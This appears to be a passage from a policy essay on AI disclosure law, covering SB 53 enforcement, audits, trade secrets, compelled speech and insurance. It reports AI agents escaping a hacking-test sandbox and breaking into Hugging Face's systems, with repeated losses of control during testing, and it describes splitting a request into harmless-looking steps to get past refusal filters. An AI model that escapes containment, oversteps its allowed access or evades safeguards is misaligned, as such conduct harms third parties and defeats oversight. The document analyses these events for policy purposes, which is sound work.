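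The federal government has already imposed an AI disclosure mandate on itself. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies with known uses did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system, one of the best-known uses in government, and academic researchers found the omission. Agencies disagreed about what counted as AI, and small agencies struggled more than large ones. Frontier developers should manage better because they have more money and expertise and could be fined. But outsiders caught the customs agency's omission because travellers could see the cameras, and outsiders cannot see a test that a developer ran on an unreleased model.

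This makes gaming easier, and a developer has more ways to do it than a heart surgeon does. It can choose tests that its model is likely to pass, put little effort into provoking dangerous behaviour, or rerun a test until it gets a result it likes. If a model gives dangerous help in 5 percent of attempts, it has a 36 percent chance of a perfect score on a test of 20 attempts. A developer that runs the test three times and publishes the best result has a 74 percent chance of reporting a perfect score.

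Government checks can also lapse, as they did with food labels. Government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry, and the FDA later stopped taking random samples. Bommasani and colleagues based their call for independent checks partly on the history of consumer products and energy. The water suppliers could hide bad samples among good ones only because the rule was based on a percentage, which suggests a cheaper partial remedy. If a developer had to report every run of a required test, readers could at least see whether a perfect score came from the first attempt or the fiftieth.

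## Holding developers to their published safety promises

A developer that had to report every run of a safety test could still lie about the results. Most free-market thinkers accept that the state should punish such a lie. To do so, an official needs to know what the company told the public and whether it was true, but not which precautions a developer should take.

### Deception under federal and California law

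Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in most industries. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. The commission has long applied this rule to privacy policies. If a company promises not to sell its users' data and then sells it, it has deceived them, even if no law required the promise. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order.

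This rule fits catastrophic risk less well because it protects customers. A bank might have bought a model even if it had known that the developer was lying about its safeguards against biological weapons, so a court might decide that the lie did not matter to the purchase. SB 53 applies regardless of what customers would have done. It forbids frontier developers to deceive or materially mislead the public about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own safety framework.

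Shortly before the final vote, legislators narrowed this ban to exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a company tests a model thoroughly, reports that it gives no useful help with weapons, and learns a month later that it does, the report was wrong but probably lawful. The company could not claim good faith if its managers had already seen the model give such help. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe but had never tested it might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness one.

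The exception covers only statements. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that promised outside testing before every release and then skipped it could owe a penalty even if it had said nothing false.

California requires covered AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The duty to comply goes further than ordinary fraud law, under which a broken promise is usually fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it. A strict libertarian could therefore accept the ban on false statements but reject the duty to comply. That duty is still fairly mild, since a developer must either follow its own plan or tell the public that it has a different one.

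The late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fell from 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the new maximum is 0.005 percent.

Fines of this size should work better for promises that are cheap to keep. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-five chance that the attorney general will catch a breach and win the maximum penalty of $1 million, for an expected cost of $200,000. That is enough to make it publish a table of test results that costs $50,000 to prepare, but far too little to make it delay a release if the delay would cost $100 million. The original $10 million would not have been enough either, even if the state caught every breach. For the promises that matter most to safety, enforcement has to depend mainly on embarrassment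 and on whatever else a court can order.

### Employees as a source of evidence

A developer's employees can often tell whether it skipped a test, which the attorney general cannot see. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

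Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a developer's staff. An engineer in the sales department who learned that the company had ignored its framework would not be covered. But California's general labour law already protects employees who report a violation of law to the government. Since SB 53 makes it illegal to break a published framework, the engineer could probably rely on that law, though his position would be weaker if he reported a danger that broke no rule.

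A dispute at OpenAI has since raised the question of what safety staff may tell outsiders. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

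The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, the private evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

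The public evidence does not establish which account is right. A company may have good reasons to restrict what its staff share with outsiders, even if an employee has good reasons to think a restriction hides a danger. But METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53's whistleblower clause does not appear to cover what an employee tells METR. That gap will matter more if states start relying on private auditors, because auditors who interview staff need them to answer freely. A legislature could close the gap by adding auditors to the list of people employees may report to.

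### Promises that change when they become costly

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by capability and specified the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

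On February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. Firstpost quotes the company as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Anthropic explained that governments had begun to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, while federal discussion of safety had made little progress. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the old policy had fallen behind the technology.

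The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic doubted that following the old principle would make the world safer while the company had competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at the company when it made the earlier commitments.

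The argument about competitors may be correct, since the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and three careless ones continue. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when a rival is about to get ahead. Fraud law offers no remedy here because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons.

Although version 3.0 dropped a promise about what Anthropic would do, it added promises about what the company would publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and review by outsiders. Anyone who wants to enforce the policy must also track its revisions, because Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

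OpenAI has also changed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said a revision that April sharpened the focus on the most important risks and strengthened the requirements for reducing them. The revision also removed persuasion, which the first version had treated as a danger if a model could move almost anyone to act. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, but in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing.

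Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called one of the thresholds for hacking ability vague and said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse had to provide. Vague wording is a particular problem for a law that enforces a company's own promises. If a developer promises "sufficient" safeguards and decides for itself what is sufficient, a prosecutor will find it very hard to show that the developer broke its promise.

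In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes its older framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. The new one covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so the category probably came from the European code. A legal duty seems to have led OpenAI to restore a commitment it had dropped when it was voluntary.

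OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework again in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. A company that revises a rule when a model is about to trigger it may be fixing an outdated rule or avoiding an inconvenient one. SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons for such changes, which can help readers judge the motive, but the law does not let anyone reject a poor reason.

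The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Zhu's count of framework revisions supports this conclusion, at least for existing commitments. Enforcement could make this worse, because penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to promise less. The possible fines are too small to have much effect on their own, but a company's lawyers will also consider how a bold commitment would look as evidence in other lawsuits.

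### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noted that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. It argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that the company did not appear to have used them.

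According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

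In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

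The September allegation looks stronger because outsiders can check more of it by comparing a specific commitment with a published report. The February allegation depended on a disputed sentence and on what OpenAI's staff knew about the model's autonomy. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but that would not fully answer the complaint about loss of control, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework.

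If OpenAI did break the law, the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, the total would be $3 million if the court counted three reports and $12 million if it counted twelve missing tiers. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

However, California has sued OpenAI over a more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation.

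The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had already escaped. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

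The claim about misleading assurances is a traditional anti-fraud claim that California could have brought without any AI statute. That supports free-market analysts who would start with existing law. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but 400 proven violations would reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. OpenAI could lose on the nuisance claim, however, even if everything it told the public was true. A judge would then have to consider what precautions the company should have taken, which the anti-fraud approach was meant to avoid.

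The complaint also shows how hard it is to collect evidence after the fact. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state accuses it of refusing to provide detailed information about them and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has trouble learning what a developer knows.

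### What an independent auditor could check

Developers have good reasons not to publish some of the evidence that outsiders need. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, including examples that the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public report could not have reached that judgment.

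Outside reviewers currently get information from AI developers on the companies' terms. A METR employee who helped run a review of several developers writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the reviewers had to connect every question to a particular risk. This meant they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff examined the answers before METR received them, and the companies decided what to redact. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about doors that might be unlocked.

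*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a more rigorous system. Private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. The 48 listed authors include Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Several other authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from such a scheme.

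The auditors would need to examine how a developer trains its models and allocates its computing power, read its governance records, and interview its staff. They could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted version of the report, while the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Because a model or its safeguards can change within weeks, each conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

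Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. This level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which requires more access to private information and an examination of the whole organisation. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

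An auditor with second-level access could probably have resolved much of the September dispute by asking whether OpenAI had assigned the missing tiers. The February dispute would have been harder to resolve because, even if the auditor had examined the evidence on the model's autonomy, someone would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence required. A law could let the auditor adopt the stricter reading unless the company had clarified the text before release, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

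It is hard to keep auditors independent when the companies they examine pay them, as they do in many industries. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an audit firm might have few clients. A firm with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. Illinois lets the developer hire the auditor but forbids fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

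The state could instead assign the auditor and recover the cost through a levy on developers. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so collecting the money would not be hard. This arrangement would make auditors less dependent on the companies, but officials would choose them, which analysts who fear political favouritism may like even less. Ball's certification plan has the opposite problem, because developers would choose their own certifiers.

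An audit of truthfulness fits the anti-fraud rationale well because the auditor checks the company's claims but leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants more than such an audit. It complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 mostly support this complaint. A small nonprofit found the alleged breaches by reading public documents, and Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

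Audits would not address ARI's other complaint, that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer must promise and lets it drop a promise by publishing an update. A developer could pass an audit by keeping very weak promises. ARI therefore wants federal agencies to set minimum standards. Most free-market analysts reject this because officials would then be choosing the precautions. Comparing each developer with the industry's best practices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, is a possible compromise. It would expose a company whose promises were much weaker than its rivals', but would help little if the leading developers all weakened the same promise, as the Future of Life Institute found they had done with their commitments to pause.

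## What disclosure costs in trade secrets, security and free speech

An auditor can examine a company's secrets without making them public. A duty to publish, however, creates paperwork and can also reveal a trade secret to a rival, help an attacker, or make a company say something it would rather not say. How serious these problems are depends mostly on what the law requires.

### What a rival would learn

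PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, which still protects an invention after publication, a trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. Publishing it therefore destroys most of its value, and a court cannot later make it secret again.

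The prospect of that loss can also discourage useful work. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million cleaning a dataset and expects the better model to earn it an extra $80 million. If it must publish enough for rivals to copy the work and take half of that gain, it would lose $10 million overall, so it would leave the data as it is.

The items that a law might demand differ greatly in how much they give away.

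| Item | What a rival learns | Likely loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk policy | Which dangers the company tests for and what it promises to do | Very small, since leading companies already publish one |
| Test results | How capable the model is and where it is weak | Small after release, when rivals can test the product themselves; larger before |
| Safeguards | How to build a similar filter or monitor | Moderate, though the public gains if rivals copy it |
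| Training data | Which sources are worth buying or collecting | Small for a general summary, large for a detailed list |
| Training methods | How to build a comparable model | Large |

The three state laws on catastrophic risk mostly require risk policies and summaries of tests, and they let companies redact trade secrets. Protecting intellectual property is therefore a weak reason to oppose them, but a better reason to worry about a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

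AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the training data summary the law requires must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no threshold for company size.

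xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued three days before the law took effect. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would.

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. The strength of a claim depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. This helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more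 than two years before the legislature passed it. A developer that trains a model after a disclosure law passes has a weaker claim.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI also argued that the law was an outright seizure of its trade secrets, but a commentator at LawAI knew of nobody who had ever won that argument about trade secrets.

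xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on November 18. The company argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

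Other companies' disclosures suggest that compliance does them little harm. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this, and neither would an illustrator who wanted to know whether a model had trained on her drawings. When Sokhansanj wrote in January, the attorney general had not yet specified how much detail the law requires.

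### What an attacker would learn

A safety report can help the people it is meant to guard against. For example, a system card might report that a model refuses 99 percent of direct requests for help with a toxin, but only 70 percent of requests that split the job into harmless-looking steps. Someone who asks directly would need about 100 attempts on average to get an answer, and the company would probably close their account first. Someone who has read the card would know to split up the request, which would reduce the average to three or four attempts.

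A university that gives its students access to the model needs the same fact, because it could then watch for requests of that kind. Other developers need it too, because their filters may have the same weakness. If the card gave only an average refusal rate, it would help the attacker less, but the university would not know which requests to watch for.

Foreign competitors can learn from an announcement that a model has a new ability, even if the announcement reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a foreign laboratory could spend $100 million trying to develop that ability, and that success would be worth $400 million. If the laboratory thinks its chance of success is 10 percent, it expects to lose $60 million and does not try. Then an American company announces that its own model has the ability. If the laboratory now puts its chance at 50 percent, it expects to gain $100 million and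 goes ahead.

Legislators can reduce these harms in several ways. One is to let a company redact a document but require it to explain why, as the state laws do. A legislator who reads "we withheld the wording that defeats our filter" at least learns that such wording exists. But a company determined to reveal nothing can give a reason too vague to be useful.

A law can instead require developers to share the details only with officials. This keeps the details from most attackers, but an office that stores the known weaknesses of every leading model becomes an attractive target for spies. Outside scientists also can't check the details for mistakes.

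Delaying disclosure works well when someone can fix the weakness before it is published. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. An AI developer could likewise fix a filter before describing how it had failed. Delay helps much less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix copies people already have.

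Finally, a company can disclose that a capability exists without explaining how the company achieved it, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. This protects trade secrets almost completely, but some security risk remains, as the example of the foreign laboratory shows.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Two developers recently combined several of these methods. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to resist attacks by quantum computers.

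The companies did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Three days before the statement, federal agencies had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

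This was enough for a bank or a hospital to start replacing its old encryption. It did not need to know which algorithm was weak, because the remedy was the same in every case. Limited disclosure worked unusually well here because a replacement already existed. If the companies had announced an unspecified new way to make a pathogen, a hospital could have done very little in response.

Even so, the bank could not tell which of its systems to replace first, or whether messages that a spy had recorded in earlier years were at risk. New encryption does not protect those messages. Bitcoin owners had a similar problem. The signatures that prove who may spend a bitcoin depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement does not specify whether the weaknesses affect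 it. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 percent but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

The public also could not judge how serious the problem was. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a notice issued the same day, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is large but some way off. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent, but outsiders have only the companies' and governments' word for that. Without the dates, outsiders also cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

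Attackers also learned that AI can find such weaknesses, and that they should look in the mathematics of the older systems. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought the warning was worth the risk, since they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their judgment seems right to the extent that others would have found the weaknesses anyway, which is hard for an outsider to estimate.

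No disclosure mandate seems to have prompted the statement. SB 53 would not have required even a confidential incident report for a mathematical discovery that has hurt nobody. The Rupture Brief complains that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private holders of this knowledge. That should make free-market analysts who fear an alliance between large companies and the state uncomfortable, even if they agree that publishing the methods would have been reckless.

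### When the state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, but courts give the government more leeway with commercial speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this possibility.

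Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (Harrow and Rashkovich, 2026) sets out this test in support of California against xAI. If the test does not apply, the state may face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a very close fit, and the state usually loses.

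The Supreme Court declined to apply *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state programmes that provided it. The Court reasoned that the notice was not about the clinics' own services and that abortion was a controversial topic. It added that it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

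The most worrying precedent for AI laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned California's AB 587. That law required large social media platforms to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, held that these provisions probably failed strict scrutiny. He wrote that whether a company regards posts about election fraud as misinformation is "sensitive, constitutionally protected speech" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). The panel did not decide whether the state could make platforms disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

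A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that platforms write risk assessments reporting how their designs might expose children to harmful but lawful material. The court wrote that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", as the American Enterprise Institute recounts.

SB 53 also requires risk assessments, but they cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, where companies' political opinions matter much less. A developer could object that a model's answers about viruses are lawful speech too. Whether that objection succeeds probably depends on what the report has to contain. A duty to publish a judgement, such as "We consider the remaining risk acceptable", is much more vulnerable under *X Corp.* than a duty to publish a fact about a product, such as "The model completed 12 of 40 virology tasks".

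Scientific disagreement can also make a statement controversial. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a cancer warning that California required for glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, partly because reputable scientists disagreed about the danger. A law that required AI developers to publish a state-written warning of catastrophe might fail for the same reason. SB 53 is easier to defend in court because it lets companies write their own frameworks, a freedom its critics dislike.

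The disclosures that many conservatives want are probably more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If the duty Burtell and Mahmood propose required developers to explain how their models treat disputed political subjects, it would look a lot like AB 587. Requiring them to publish model specifications they had already written would be safer, because the *X Corp.* panel distinguished a platform's existing policies from its opinions about them.

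Catastrophic-risk laws such as SB 53 may be harder to defend as regulations of commercial speech. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Even so, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, though not the likelihood it needed to block the law. SB 53 has a weaker link to any purchase, since it mainly protects people other than the buyer, and some of its reports concern models that are not for sale. Harrow and Rashkovich cite precedents that could help defend such laws, including a decision that upheld labels telling buyers that a product contains mercury and how to dispose of it, which also protect people who never bought the product.

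Reports to officials may be easier to defend. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their prices, costs and profits to the state. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* concludes from the decision that laws requiring such reports now face strict scrutiny in that circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement.

The Supreme Court may overturn that decision. The drug companies' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Court whether a reporting law can satisfy the First Amendment merely by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about particular products. Free-market supporters of AI disclosure give a similar reason for it. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views on the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled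 Speech Law*, considers this a sign that the Court may take it. If the Court ruled for the drug companies, states would probably have to defend AI disclosure on grounds of public safety instead.

The xAI case concerns training data, but a broad ruling that applied strict scrutiny could also threaten the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Rashkovich expects California to win, but he worries that repeated requests to block such laws could get them suspended unpredictably while models improve.

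### Who decides what to leave out

Each redaction makes a disclosure less costly and usually less useful. A hypothetical safety report with three findings shows why it matters who chooses what to redact. The numbers are in arbitrary units.

| Finding | Value to the public | Harm from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model often gives useful help with a pathogen | 10 | 1 |
| Safeguards stop 97 percent of such requests | 8 | 2 |
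| A particular disguised wording gets through | 4 | 20 |

Publishing all three findings has a net value of −1. Withholding only the disguised wording raises that to 15. Sharing the wording in confidence with officials and outside testers raises it to 17, if doing so preserves 3 of the wording's 4 units of value and causes 1 unit of harm.

But the developer may not want to publish any of this. The first two findings would embarrass it, and it would get little of the benefit that publishing them brings the public. If nobody checks its redactions, it can defeat the mandate by withholding all three as security matters.

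Oregon's experience suggests that companies will use such an exemption heavily. According to the opinions of Koh and Bea (2025) in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, more than four per report. By December 2023 they had made more than 10,500. The state may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but had never done so. Many of the claims may have been justified, but an official who receives thousands of them cannot examine each one closely.

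Heavy redaction can also weaken a law's defence in court. xAI argued that information about training data would not help any consumer compare models. Judge Bernal thought this strained credulity, but he might find the argument more credible if every company posted a summary as general as OpenAI's. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that its law advances its purpose, which is hard if the published documents contain almost nothing.

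There are so few frontier developers that someone could realistically check every redaction. Illinois already gives its auditors the unredacted documents, and a legislature could ask auditors to confirm that each omission protects a real secret or prevents a real danger. The legislature could also make redactions expire. For example, once most organisations have replaced their old encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI could at least publish when they found the weaknesses, so that outsiders could judge how promptly they reported them. Details of how a model helped with a pathogen may never be safe to publish, so an auditor or official would have to judge those on the public's behalf.

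## Whether insurers, courts and investors can use what is disclosed

Supporters of market-based governance hope that disclosure will help insurers, courts and investors make careless developers pay for the risks they take, leaving government with less to regulate. Whether it can do so depends on what the disclosures contain, but even a heavily redacted safety report may be useful to people with money at stake.

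### How disclosure could separate two developers

Suppose two developers each want $1 billion of insurance for a year. The safer one has a 0.5 percent chance of a loss that size, and the riskier one has a 2 percent chance. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, their fair premiums are $5 million and $20 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge both the average, $12.5 million.

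The safer developer may decide that $12.5 million is too much to pay to cover an expected loss of $5 million, and go without insurance. The insurer is then left with only the riskier developer, whose expected loss is $20 million, and must raise the premium to match. Economists call this adverse selection. The customers most eager to buy at a given price are those who expect the largest losses.

If both developers published results from the same tests, and those results predicted losses, the insurer could charge them different prices. Even an imperfect report would help, such as the one in the table that classifies each developer correctly 80 percent of the time.

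| What the insurer can learn | Safer developer's average premium | Riskier developer's average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| A report that is right 80 percent of the time | $9.8 million | $15.2 million |
| Each developer's true risk | $5 million | $20 million |

Better information also lets insurers reward precautions. Suppose the riskier developer could become as safe as the other by spending $10 million a year. If the insurer can see the improvement, the premium falls by $15 million and the developer saves a net $5 million. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and an insured developer has little financial reason to spend the money, a problem known as moral hazard.

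An insurer doesn't strictly need a law to get this information, because it can refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions. But a mandate could give it the same measurements from every company, and records of incidents at companies it has never covered.

The premium for a $1 billion policy is also a poor measure of trillion-dollar harms. Imagine two developers that each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. One disaster would do $2 billion of damage and the other $1 trillion, so the expected harms are $10 million and $5 billion a year. Both developers would pay $5 million a year for $1 billion of cover, because the insurer has no reason to care about damage above the limit.

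### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

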